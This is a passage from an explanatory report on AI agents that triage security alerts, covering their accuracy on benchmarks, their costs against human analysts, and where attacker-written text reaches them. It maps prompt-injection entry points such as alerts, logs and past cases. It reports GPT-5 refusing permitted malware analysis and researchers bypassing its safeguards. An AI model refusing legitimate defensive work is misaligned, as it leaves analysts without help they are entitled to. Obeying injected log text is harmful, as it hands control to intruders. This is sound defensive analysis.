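A good record contains every search, with its exact terms and results. The transcripts that Tsegai and colleagues kept also show whether a search failed or ran and found nothing, which matters because an agent could write "no suspicious activity found" in either case.

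Slack's specialist agents must cite the tool calls behind their findings, so a reviewer can check the original data. Another model reviewed 170,000 findings this way and rated slightly over a quarter below "plausible". The reviewing model can be wrong too, so this isn't an error rate, but it's a good reason to keep the citations.

Elastic's pipeline records its steps clearly, including a reason for every automatic closure and a separate comment from each specialist. With the general agent, an auditor also has to work out why it chose one method over another. The full conversations have been harder to access in both designs. In July 2026, Elastic wrote that only the user who created a conversation could read it, so engineers who wanted to study an agent's behaviour had to run test alerts under their own accounts. The company says the triage feature in version 9.5 of its product lets analysts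 open the agent's conversation from the alert.

### Where outsiders' text enters

All of these designs put text that outsiders may have written into the model's context. Intruders can choose the names of their files and the commands they run. Someone visiting a website chooses which address to request, and can make the browser describe itself in any words they like. This text can reach an agent at several points:

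| Point of entry | Text an outsider may have written |
|---|---|
| The alert | Command lines, file names, web addresses, browser descriptions |
| The background note | The same kinds of text from related alerts and other services |
| Search results | Text fields in any matching log entry |
| The case file | Passages that earlier agents quoted in their comments |
| Past cases | Passages that analysts or agents quoted in older investigations |

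In another Elastic pipeline, which the company described in August 2026, an agent looks for patterns in up to 30 days of closed cases on the same rule, including analysts' comments and earlier AI summaries. If a past case quotes an attacker's text, the agent could read that text weeks later while investigating a different alert.

Designers can reduce how much of this text the model reads. Elastic recommends sending the triage agent selected fields instead of the full alert, but these include command lines because they are often important evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tell their investigating agent that for some attacks, the alert's own text, such as the requested path or the browser description, is often the only signal. Removing everything an attacker could have written would make those attacks much harder to recognise.

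Elastic's agent for finding patterns in past cases has no tools, so it can't search the logs or change anything directly. Elastic says the lack of tools ensures that injected content can't override the agent's behaviour. But the agent still writes an analysis of the patterns and recommends a severity, and the next agent, which does have tools, reads both before it investigates.

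## How often do agents judge alerts correctly?

In published tests, the share of attacks that agents miss ranges from a few per cent to more than two thirds. The most useful test of triage is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. It requires agents to find their own evidence, and it counts missed attacks separately from false alarms. The researchers tried five standard methods, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from an attack. A sixth method, which they designed after studying these mistakes, dismissed 3.1%.

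### Five methods, one model

The researchers replayed four days of public logs, recorded during a staged attack on a company network, into a live SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised. The attack caused 225 of these, and routine activity, such as people logging in to read their email, caused the other 1,022.

Every method used the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

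| Method | What the agent does | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after reading the last result, up to five times | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
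| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks. It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, compared with 28,000 for Self-Consistency and 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification. Tsegai and colleagues conclude that using extra computation for repeated attempts or self-review isn't enough to improve triage, but not that extra computation is harmful in itself.

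Direct-Prompt judged 92.6% of all alerts correctly, while a program that dismissed every alert would have scored 82%. Nearly all of Direct-Prompt's mistakes were missed attacks, and it raised one false alarm in 1,022 harmless alerts.

Of these 225 attacks, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five methods. If a SOC escalated every alert that any method flagged, the false-negative rate would fall to 11.6%. But the SOC would have to run all five methods on every alert, and analysts would receive 27% of them.

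### Why the agents missed attacks

The transcripts of all 6,235 investigations show that agents treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can also return nothing because the agent chose the wrong search term or time window.

Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. The attack had caused 211 of these (18%), the same share as in the whole sample, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. Continuing to search didn't reliably help. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when all its searches returned records, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

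Self-review made the verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and creating 79 new ones. Most of the new mistakes were false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong, mostly by dismissing attacks it had already caught. The number of attacks it caught fell from 121 before the review to 67 afterwards.

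Self-Refine retrieved no new records in 74 of its 95 reversals, so the model was only reinterpreting the same material. Slack's engineers had more success when they used a separate model call to question the evidence.

The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating it. A dismissal ought to need more evidence because it usually ends the investigation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Three of the other methods also made fewer successful searches before dismissals, and Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

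### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to avoid these three failures. It splits the work between three model roles and an ordinary program:

1. The *Strategist* reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The program, called the Executor, runs them and records the results.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it.
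3. The *Adversary* sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The *Judge* weighs the verdict and the challenge, then decides or asks for another round of searches, up to three rounds in total. It needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate. To dismiss, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert.

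In one case, an email account logged in seven times within three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist called this an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person. The Adversary replied that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

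AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms, for an investigation load of 18.4%. It made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. It got an empty result in only ten of the attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other methods, so the records were available in most cases.

The low number of missed attacks is mostly due to the Strategist, rather than the argument between the agents. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all of them false alarms. Without the Adversary and the Judge, AIDA would have missed the same seven attacks and raised 43 false alarms instead of 12.

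A smaller experiment, on 300 alerts, gave a similar result. The Strategist alone missed four of the 54 alerts that came from the attack. The full system also missed four, though it used more than five times as many tokens. This is probably partly because the Strategist's instructions are to treat a missed attack as far worse than a false alarm, and not to take a lack of related events as evidence that an alert is harmless.

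The same experiment suggests that the Judge is worth having, because false alarms rose from one to nine when the Adversary made the final decision instead. It is unclear whether the Adversary helps. The full system missed four attacks and raised one false alarm, while AIDA without the Adversary missed two attacks and raised four false alarms. Differences that small could easily be chance.

### How far the result carries

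Of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, 220 came from reconnaissance, in which the intruder scanned a website for hidden pages and for weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran it. AIDA missed four of the other five. Five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but they include the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges, which a SOC would especially want to catch.

The sample also made the attack unusually easy to separate from normal activity. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA on both measures. This approach would be unreliable in practice, because broken links and faulty software also cause web errors. But the sample contained no such harmless errors, so the agents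 never had to tell them apart from the attack.

Some of the "missed attacks" were also arguably reasonable dismissals. At the Illinois research centre, failed attack attempts caused over a quarter of the alerts, and a busy analyst might well close an alert about a failed request for a web page. The benchmark counts this as a miss if the request was part of the attack. That is defensible, because the same intruder went on to do something worse, but a 40% false-negative rate therefore doesn't mean that 40% of break-ins would succeed unnoticed.

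The researchers tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days. To test it elsewhere, they ran it unchanged on 337 alerts from a second staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It missed one of the 20 attack alerts. This is encouraging, but the logs come from the same dataset family, and with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%.

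Results also depend on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert set when it ran AIDA, while the older Llama 3.1 8B caught only about 9% of the attacks. GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models by late 2025, so 40.4% is probably too pessimistic for the standard methods with a current model. Tsegai and colleagues didn't give the alerts to human analysts, so nobody knows how many attacks a tier 1 analyst would have missed.

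### Ten attacks among 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, and real attacks cause ten of them. Suppose also that Direct-Prompt and AIDA make mistakes at the same rates as in ALERT-BENCH. The table compares them with a program that dismisses everything:

| Daily result | Dismiss everything | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts missed | 10 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| False alarms passed to analysts | 0 | 10 | 117 |
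| All alerts passed to analysts | 0 | 16 | 127 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.90% | 99.86% | 98.82% |

Ranking the three systems by accuracy puts them in exactly the wrong order. Direct-Prompt misses 13 times as many attacks as AIDA, but its accuracy is a percentage point higher because harmless alerts vastly outnumber attack alerts. Over a year, Direct-Prompt would miss about 1,475 attack alerts and AIDA about 113.

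The share of closed alerts that were harmless is just as misleading. For Direct-Prompt it would be 99.96%, even though the agent misses two in five attack alerts.

AIDA's investigation load of 18.4% also depends on how common attacks were in the test, where 18% of alerts came from the attack. In this example, AIDA would pass on only 1.3% of alerts, but about one in 13 of those would come from a real attack, compared with 19 in 20 in the test. Analysts would spend most of their time on false alarms and might start to distrust AIDA.

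An agent that misses one alert may still catch the attack, because many attacks set off more than one. If an attack caused three alerts and Direct-Prompt judged each independently, it would miss all three less than 7% of the time. In practice it would probably miss all three more often, because whatever led it to dismiss one alert may apply to the others too.

### Other tests of triage

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* and concluded that methods of assessing security agents often can't be compared. The tests of alert triage differ in what they give the agent and which mistakes they count.

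Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested newer models on 135 alerts as part of a benchmark called SIABench. On the smaller of their two sets, with 35 alerts, four models scored as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught, out of 5 | Harmless alerts dismissed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 4 | 27 |
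| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 85.7% | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 4 | 14 |

The models' accuracy ranged from 51% to 97%. Each model missed one of the five attacks, so the difference came entirely from how many harmless alerts each escalated. Five attacks are too few to compare false-negative rates, but on the larger set, GPT-5 caught 48 of 50 attacks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50.

These results are much better than those of the standard methods in ALERT-BENCH. One likely reason is that the models are newer. Another is that SIABench gives the agent a file of the relevant network traffic, so it doesn't have to work out where to look. That could make a big difference, because searches that found nothing caused many of the mistakes in ALERT-BENCH.

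The more accurate system can still miss more critical threats. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), a group of three language models that decided by majority vote was 82.8% accurate and missed 29.2% of critical threats. GPT-4o-mini, one of the three, was 82.6% accurate by itself and missed 20.8%. The paper rates the group as the best overall trade-off because it raised fewer false alarms, but a SOC more concerned about missed attacks might prefer the single model.

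An agent can also avoid missing attacks by never dismissing an alert. Eilertsen and colleagues ran their pipeline 100 times on logs from one attack and 100 times on harmless logs from a quiet period. With GPT-5-mini, the pipeline recognised the attack every time but returned "uncertain" in all 100 runs on the harmless logs. If uncertain cases go to an analyst, it would have escalated every alert and saved no work.

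In the same experiment, Claude 3 Haiku assessed identical harmless logs 100 times. It returned "benign" 89 times, "uncertain" ten times and "malicious" once, so an analyst who reran the investigation could get a different answer.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) has the advantage of using real investigations from companies' SOCs. Its system divided triage between several agents with different roles and escalated an alert if any line of investigation found cause. On alerts that needed action, the system had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent using the same tools. The F1 score combines the share of real cases caught with the share of escalations that were correct, and a perfect system scores 1.

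CORTEX's F1 score of 0.78 combines missed alerts and unnecessary escalations, and the results table doesn't report the two separately for these alerts. The system may have missed hardly any of the alerts that needed action if it escalated too much, or 36% of them if every escalation was correct.

Wei and colleagues report that the "false-positive rate" fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they define this rate using only alerts that the system called non-actionable, where a wrong verdict would normally be a missed case. It's therefore unclear whether the improvement means fewer false alarms or fewer missed attacks.

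### Tests of deeper investigation

Several benchmarks test how well agents can establish what an intruder did, which is the work that follows triage. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), agents search 57 tables of logs to answer questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company, and can earn partial credit for intermediate findings. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents unverified leads and checks whether they gather enough evidence for each of the attacker's actions. *LEGION* (2026) tests investigations in noisy logs.

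*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) is closer to an exam, with multiple-choice questions about malware and threat intelligence reports. A model gets credit only if it picks every correct option and no others. *Choose your fighter*, from Cisco's security research group Talos, tests newer models on computer-generated SOC scenarios.

| Source | What the score measures | Result | Models |
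|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Answers found in the logs, with partial credit | 0.606 out of 1 | Claude Opus 4.5, the best tested |
| Jajodia and colleagues | Incidents with every question answered correctly | 8 out of 25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacker actions with sufficient evidence found | 44.3% | Average of 11 models |
| *LEGION* | Findings about the attack that the agent reported | 91–96% | Frontier agents in late 2026 |
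| Deason and colleagues | Malware questions answered perfectly | 23–34% | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| Deason and colleagues | Threat intelligence questions answered perfectly | 43–53% | Models from 2025 or earlier |
| Talos | Median score on SOC scenarios | 96.25 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the best tested |

None of these scores is a false-negative rate for alerts, because a model could fail a CyberSOCEval question by overlooking one option out of ten and still recognise that the program was malicious. Random guessing would get 0.63% of the malware questions right, so even the lowest score reflects some skill. Deason and colleagues warn against using the results to predict how a model would perform in a real SOC.

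ExCyTIn-Bench shows progress between models most clearly. GPT-4.1, the model used in ALERT-BENCH, scored 0.338, GPT-5.1 scored 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. Much of the difficulty still lies in searching the logs. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the logs but 0.459 with only the security alerts, which left it less irrelevant material to search.

In the longer investigations, the agents that Wang and colleagues tested found enough evidence for 44.3% of the attacker's recoverable actions, but the records cited in the agents' reports supported only 25.0%. An analyst checking those citations would have to repeat some of the search.

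In *LEGION*, between 28% and 39% of the reported indicators of compromise, such as addresses or files linked to the intruder, were wrong. These errors would waste an analyst's time in a written report, and might cut off harmless traffic if an agent could block addresses by itself.

Strong models also sometimes refuse this work. GPT-5 returned policy errors on some of Jajodia and colleagues' scenarios, and they had to bypass its safeguards to complete the test. A SOC would need an agreed way to handle such refusals, because an agent can't rule out malware if it refuses to examine it.

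### What vendors say about accuracy

Vendors publish much less about missed attacks than about speed. Wei and colleagues note that Radiant Security and Dropzone AI advertise how completely their agents investigate alerts and how much time this saves. An agent could investigate each alert within a minute and still dismiss real attacks. The figures from Huntress and Blackpoint don't show missed attacks either.

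CORTEX comes closer to an accuracy claim. Four of its seven authors work at Fluency Security, so they had a commercial interest in a good result, but they also published the system's extra computing needs and its median time per alert, which was more than three times that of the single agent.

Microsoft (2025) compared new models on ExCyTIn-Bench, which its researchers helped to build, with the 56.3% achieved by older techniques such as retrying. That comparison is hard to apply to a SOC. The older agent could try a question up to three times but needed to know its score to decide whether to try again, and an analyst has no correct answers to score against.

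All 11 AI models tested failed a benchmark published by Simbian, which sells SOC agents (Williams, 2026, *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*). Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result. Simbian benefits if customers conclude that they need a product built around a model rather than the model alone. That doesn't make the result wrong, but a buyer would also need to know how Simbian's own agents perform on the same test.

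A customer could check an agent by having people review some of the alerts it closed, but a small sample would reveal little. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, Direct-Prompt would close 9,984, including four from attacks. Someone who reviewed 500 closed alerts at random would have an 81% chance of finding no attacks, even though the agent was missing two in five attacks. Staging harmless imitations of attacks and counting how many the agent dismissed would give a much better estimate, at least for the kinds of attack the SOC thought to imitate.

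## What do agents cost compared with engineers?

Most published figures for the cost of one investigation by an agent fall between two cents and $4, while 20 minutes of a typical American security analyst's time costs about $30. The saving is smaller than the difference between these figures because agents pass some alerts back to people and wrongly dismiss others, and most SOCs never paid anyone to investigate every alert.

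### What an investigation costs to run

The most detailed figures come from Elastic, whose security team compared its pipeline of specialised agents with one general agent that loads written methods as needed. Nearly all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Type of alert | Specialised agents | General agent | Ratio in dollars | Ratio in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows computer | $0.69 | $3.42 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
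| Higher-order threshold alert | $1.48 | $3.82 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| macOS computer (one specialist, no final review) | $0.23 | $1.65 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

For the Windows result, the general agent cost about five times as much as the specialised agents. Elastic advertises a 5.7-fold difference in cost, but 5.7 is the ratio of tokens. The cost ratio is lower because the specialised agents cost around 16% more per token, probably because model providers usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads, and most of the general agent's extra tokens were text that it read again.

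At 100 Windows investigations a day, the specialised agents would cost $2,070 a month and the general agent $10,260. At 1,000 a day, the bills would be $20,700 and $102,600.

The $0.69 figure is probably too low for an alert that goes through the whole pipeline. Elastic added up the median token use of each agent, and medians don't reflect the unusually long investigations that raise the average cost. The sum also doesn't seem to include the triage agent that reads each alert first. Its tokens would add roughly $0.30, so the full cost may be closer to $1. But the pipeline closes some alerts before the specialised agents run, so the average across all alerts could be well below $0.69.

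An agent's bill depends mainly on how many model calls it makes, because each call resends the whole conversation. Elastic's agents averaged about 36,000 input tokens per call, however long their instructions were. Adding 1,000 tokens of instructions to an investigation with ten calls therefore adds about 10,000 input tokens, but if the new instructions let the agent make one fewer call, they save about 36,000. This is why Elastic found that longer, more detailed instructions often made investigations cheaper.

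Investigations cost much less in research. On ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues spent $0.016 per alert with Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, and $0.109 with AIDA, which missed the fewest attacks. AIDA used less than a third as many tokens as Elastic's specialised agents did on a Windows alert, and each token cost about half as much.

RunReveal's *What do the tokens in an AI SOC cost?* gives a higher figure of about $2 per alert. The company, which sells an AI agent for SOCs, puts the range at $1 to $3 with Anthropic's Sonnet models and says the larger Opus models cost more. It says its results were fairly consistent across more than 50,000 investigations and other activities. RunReveal's author hadn't noticed a major difference in effectiveness between Sonnet and Opus but didn't publish a test, so it's unclear whether paying more for Opus produces better verdicts.

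### What an analyst costs

The median American information security analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025, or $62.11 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. For full-time private-sector workers, employers also pay $17.03 in benefits for every $36.97 in wages, an extra 46%, according to the Bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). If that proportion holds for security analysts, an hour of work costs the employer about $91.

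Median pay probably overstates the cost of a tier 1 analyst, because it covers experienced staff as well as juniors. The lowest-paid tenth earn less than $75,090 a year, which comes to at most $53 an hour with benefits.

There is less good evidence on how long an investigation takes. Huntress said that its analysts used to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each one. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh (2026), in *FinOps for SecOps*, an article from Google's cloud business, refer to "an average 30-minute chore". Both companies sell agents, so they benefit if manual work looks slow. The table shows what different amounts of time would cost:

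| Time spent on one alert | Cost at $53 an hour | Cost at $91 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | $0.29 | $0.50 |
| 20 minutes | $18 | $30 |
| 30 minutes | $26 | $45 |

D3 Security's *Cost Savings or Freed Capacity?* claims that properly investigating an alert takes $20 to $45 of analyst time. D3 sells an agent that it says costs $0.97 per alert, and it doesn't explain how it calculated either figure. Still, $20 to $45 pays for 13 to 30 minutes of a typical analyst's time, so the claim is plausible for alerts that analysts actually investigate.

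But D3 also says that a SOC handling a thousand alerts a day spends millions of dollars a year on this work. At D3's prices, the SOC would spend between $7.3 million and $16.4 million, enough to employ 43 to 97 typical analysts. Huntress's whole SOC had only 50 people. Most SOCs with that many alerts probably give many of them a brief look or none at all, so an agent can't save these SOCs the cost of proper investigations they weren't doing.

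After automatic blocking, the Illinois research centre had about 13,800 alerts a day and nine people in its SOC. If all nine had worked an eight-hour shift every day and only handled alerts, they would have had 19 seconds per alert. Nineteen seconds of a typical analyst's time costs about 50 cents, less than Elastic's 69 cents.

Investigating all those alerts would cost about $3.5 million a year at 69 cents each, or about $550,000 at AIDA's price. Nine typical analysts would cost about $1.5 million, including benefits. An agent can therefore be far cheaper than a careful human investigation and still greatly increase what a SOC spends, although the SOC would get much more thorough investigations.

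Huntress has a stronger case for real savings, because its analysts used to do the work by hand. Its agents produced about 10,000 incident reports a month. At 20 to 30 minutes each, having analysts produce them would have cost $300,000 to $450,000 a month. Huntress hasn't published what the agents cost, so the net saving is unknown.

Savings also depend on how much of the budget goes on triage. D3 calls triage labour the largest cost in most security operations, but EY's *How agentic AI will transform the SOC for strategic advantage* says that tier 1 and tier 2 work is often only a small part of a SOC's budget and that organisations should manage their expectations about savings. Neither company gives a breakdown. If triage took up 20% of the budget and agents halved the work, the SOC would save 10%, minus the cost of the agents.

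EY also has a commercial interest, because it is a consultancy that advises companies on this kind of change. It sees more value in using agents to write detection rules and respond to incidents, which is work done by expensive, skilled staff. It cites savings of more than $2 million in response costs but does not name the reports and studies behind the figure.

### Covering nights and weekends

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one SOC seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays or sickness. At $91 an hour, the seat costs about $795,000 a year. At 20 minutes per alert, analysts in that seat could investigate 72 alerts a day. Elastic's specialised agents could investigate the same number at 69 cents each, or about $18,000 a year.

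But the SOC saves the $795,000 only if it can leave the seat empty, and someone still has to respond when the agent escalates an alert at 3 a.m. One cheaper option is to have an analyst on call at home, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics says some analysts already do. This would work well if the agent rarely woke the analyst, but an agent that rarely escalates alerts might be missing attacks.

A seat also costs the same whether three or thirty alerts arrive overnight. If an agent halves the number of alerts that analysts read, the SOC may still need someone in every seat. The agent would save money mainly by letting the SOC handle more alerts without adding a seat.

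### DNSFilter's two engineers

The best-known comparison between an agent and engineers comes from DNSFilter, which sells web-filtering software. The company said in March 2026 that one agent saved it $200,000 a year, according to Claw Times' summary of a Business Insider report. The agent cost $15,000 to $16,000 a year and did the work of two full-time engineers.

These engineers answer questions from customers and don't work in a SOC. DNSFilter calls the agent's work "tier 1", but IT Brew's *DNSFilter’s support bot is moving on to bigger and better things* (2026) explains that this means simple requests, such as asking whether a product has a certain feature. The agent looks up the answer in the company's documentation and doesn't have to work out whether someone is trying to deceive it.

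The agent completed 60 tickets a week, compared with 35 for a human engineer, so it did the work of about 1.7 engineers. That figure is probably too high, because the agent gets only the easy tickets. Claw Times also reports that the agent saves support staff up to three hours a week. If that means three hours each, a team of nine would save at most 27 hours a week, less than one full-time job.

The $200,000 looks high too. Median pay for computer support specialists is $62,890, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. With benefits, 1.7 of them would cost about $141,000 a year, leaving a saving of about $125,000 after paying for the agent. DNSFilter's engineers may well earn more than the median, but each would have to cost about $117,000 a year, including benefits, for the tickets to be worth $200,000.

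The agent's price may also leave out the time people spend on it. A technical writer maintains the support website the agent learns from and is responsible for the agent's knowledge. Staff also had the agent draft replies for them to check, and added rules about what it must never say. In one case, it wrongly told a customer to bypass the reseller that DNSFilter works with.

Even with these corrections, the agent is cheap for the questions it can answer. Its annual price comes to about $5 per ticket, compared with roughly $50 for a typical support specialist who handles 35 tickets a week. But its mistakes are easier to catch than a SOC agent's, because customers can complain about a bad answer, while an intruder won't report an attack that was wrongly dismissed.

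### Including escalations and missed attacks

A simple formula can account for what happens after the agent gives its verdict:

*cost per alert = agent cost + (share escalated × analyst cost) + (attack share × miss rate × loss per miss)*

The analyst cost is the price of one human review, and the loss per miss is the average damage from wrongly dismissing an alert that came from an attack. Suppose each review costs $30, or 20 minutes of a typical analyst's time, and that analysts judge every escalated alert correctly. The results that Tsegai and colleagues obtained on 1,247 alerts then give these totals:

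| | Direct-Prompt | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cost | $20 | $136 |
| Alerts escalated to people | 135 | 230 |
| Cost of human review | $4,050 | $6,900 |
| Total, before losses from missed attacks | $4,070 | $7,036 |
| Attack alerts caught, out of 225 | 134 | 218 |
| Attack alerts missed | 91 | 7 |

Direct-Prompt costs $3.26 per alert plus 7.3% of the average loss from a missed attack alert, while AIDA costs $5.64 plus 0.56% of that loss. AIDA sends 95 more alerts to people and catches 84 more attack alerts, at about $35 for each additional one caught. It is therefore cheaper overall if missing an attack alert costs more than about $35 on average.

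Tokens account for 4% of that extra cost, and analysts' time accounts for the rest. If the agent's notes halved the time per review, the extra cost would fall to about $18 per attack alert caught. Tsegai and colleagues leave the notes' effect on review time to future work.

Spending more on tokens can also reduce the total cost. The two roles that challenge and judge AIDA's first verdict cost about 9 cents per alert, or roughly $110 over the whole test, and saved analysts from reviewing 31 false alarms, which would have cost $930.

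The loss per missed alert is the hardest number to estimate. Missing one of the many alerts about the website scan might cost nothing if an analyst saw another, but missing an alert that the intruder had gained higher privileges could be extremely expensive. An average of the two is only a rough guide, so a SOC might reasonably use a much higher loss for certain detection rules.

Having analysts read all 1,247 alerts would cost $37,410. If they made no mistakes, they would catch the seven attack alerts that AIDA missed, at an extra cost of about $4,340 each. A SOC that expected to lose more than that from each miss would then do better to pay the analysts. But analysts tired from reading over a thousand mostly harmless alerts would probably miss some attacks.

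### When attacks are rare

The $35 figure also depends on attacks being as common as they were in the test. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them from attacks, AIDA would cost about $4,270 a day more than Direct-Prompt and catch 3.7 more attack alerts, or about $1,140 for each extra alert caught.

The price is over 30 times higher because AIDA would send analysts 111 more alerts a day than Direct-Prompt, and fewer than four of those would come from an attack, compared with 84 of the 95 extra alerts in the benchmark.

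AIDA would still cost only about $4,900 a day, including human review, while investigating every alert by hand would cost $300,000. With attacks this rare, the manual approach would be worth its price only if each attack alert that AIDA missed cost at least about $950,000 on average.

The agent's own price also matters more in this case. Tokens make up 2% of AIDA's total cost in the benchmark but 22% with 10,000 alerts a day. An agent that cost $3.42 per alert, like Elastic's general agent, would add $34,200 a day, about nine times the cost of the human reviews.

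### Costs outside the token bill

The formula leaves out what a SOC pays before the first alert arrives. Elastic's figures include the model and a small charge for running each agent, but not the SIEM subscription, log storage or the engineers who built the pipeline. A company that doesn't already collect the necessary logs would also have to pay to collect them. Arctic Wolf's *The Hidden Economics of the Agentic SOC* adds the cost of connecting data sources, testing and updating agents, and setting rules for what they may do.

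Engineering time can change which of Elastic's designs is cheapest, because the general agent is easier to build and extend. At 100 investigations a day, the specialised design saves $8,190 a month, enough to pay for about 90 hours of engineering at $91 an hour. At ten a day, the saving pays for only about nine hours. A small SOC might therefore do better with the general agent. Elastic recommends starting with it for critical alerts if a team isn't ready to build the full pipeline.

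Checking the agent also costs money. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, reviewing 500 alerts the agent had closed would cost $15,000 at $30 each. That is about three times AIDA's total cost for the day, and the sample would probably contain no missed attacks. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh sensibly recommend running agents alongside the existing manual process for two to four weeks before switching, but the SOC has to pay for both during the trial.

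Bills also tend to rise during an attack. D3 notes that one intrusion can set off a hundred alerts, and the break-in at the Illinois centre set off 1,101. Investigating each one separately would cost about $760 at Elastic's lower price and $3,765 at the higher one, which is trivial compared with the damage an intruder could do. Analysts' time would be a bigger problem. If an agent correctly escalated all 1,101 alerts as separate cases, reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 367 hours. D3 and Huntress both group related alerts into one investigation, which should reduce both the bill and the review time.

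If a SOC pays for every token and its agent investigates every alert, an attacker can also increase the SOC's bill without breaking in. Scanning the network sets off more alerts and costs the attacker little.

### Token budgets and fixed prices

Chaudhary and Jagadeesh advise SOCs to compare what an agent adds to their existing tools with the computing power it needs:

| Task | Value added | Computing cost | Advice |
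|---|---|---|---|
| Writing detection rules, tier 1 triage, gathering context, summarising investigations | High | Low | Start here |
| Open-ended searches for hidden intruders, finding possible routes for an attack | High | High | Use selectively, when speed doesn't matter |
| Removing duplicate alerts, routing tickets, matching known signs of an attack | Low | Low | Leave to the SIEM |
| Processing raw logs again for every alert, in place of a SIEM | Low | High | Avoid |

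Google sells a SIEM and a triage agent, so it would profit if customers followed this advice. The advice about duplicates and raw logs still seems right, because an ordinary database query can do that work without a model. The claim that triage needs little computing power is less certain, since Elastic's two designs differed fivefold in price on the same kind of alert. Chaudhary and Jagadeesh don't give token counts or prices for any task.

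They also suggest restricting agents at first to high-priority alerts, to alerts from EDR software or to the accounts of executives and administrators. This would limit the bill, but the agent would not investigate an attack that set off only one low-priority alert. Google's product will also let customers set a token budget for each agent. A SOC that sets a budget should decide beforehand what happens when it runs out, because a surge of alerts during an attack could exhaust it when the agent was most useful.

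Arctic Wolf objects to rationing of this kind, arguing that security teams shouldn't skip investigations or give an agent less context to save money on tokens. Salaries and storage costs are fairly easy to forecast, but token use depends on the model, the amount of evidence and the number of agents. The company compares this with the early years of cloud computing, when businesses that paid by usage often struggled to predict their bills.

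Token use per investigation varies widely, from 218,000 to 786,000 in five runs of Elastic's general agent. But such differences should mostly average out over thousands of alerts, and RunReveal found its costs fairly consistent. The number of alerts and the future price of tokens are harder to predict.

Arctic Wolf sells a managed service at a fixed price, which protects the customer from both risks. Its article doesn't give the price, so a buyer can't tell how much that protection adds to the bill. A fixed price also gives the provider a reason to use cheaper models or shorter investigations, since it keeps whatever it saves on tokens. A customer would therefore want the contract to specify how many alerts the agents will investigate and how often the provider will test whether they miss attacks.

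## Do agents assist analysts or replace them?

Agents save a SOC money on staff only if it employs fewer analysts than it would without them. In the studies published so far, analysts worked alongside the AI and usually made the final decision, and employers in the G7 countries advertised more security jobs in early 2026 than a year earlier. But some vendors expect agents to take over most SOC roles. The remaining analysts would then spend much of their time checking the agents' work, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would keep checking carefully.

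### The case for replacement

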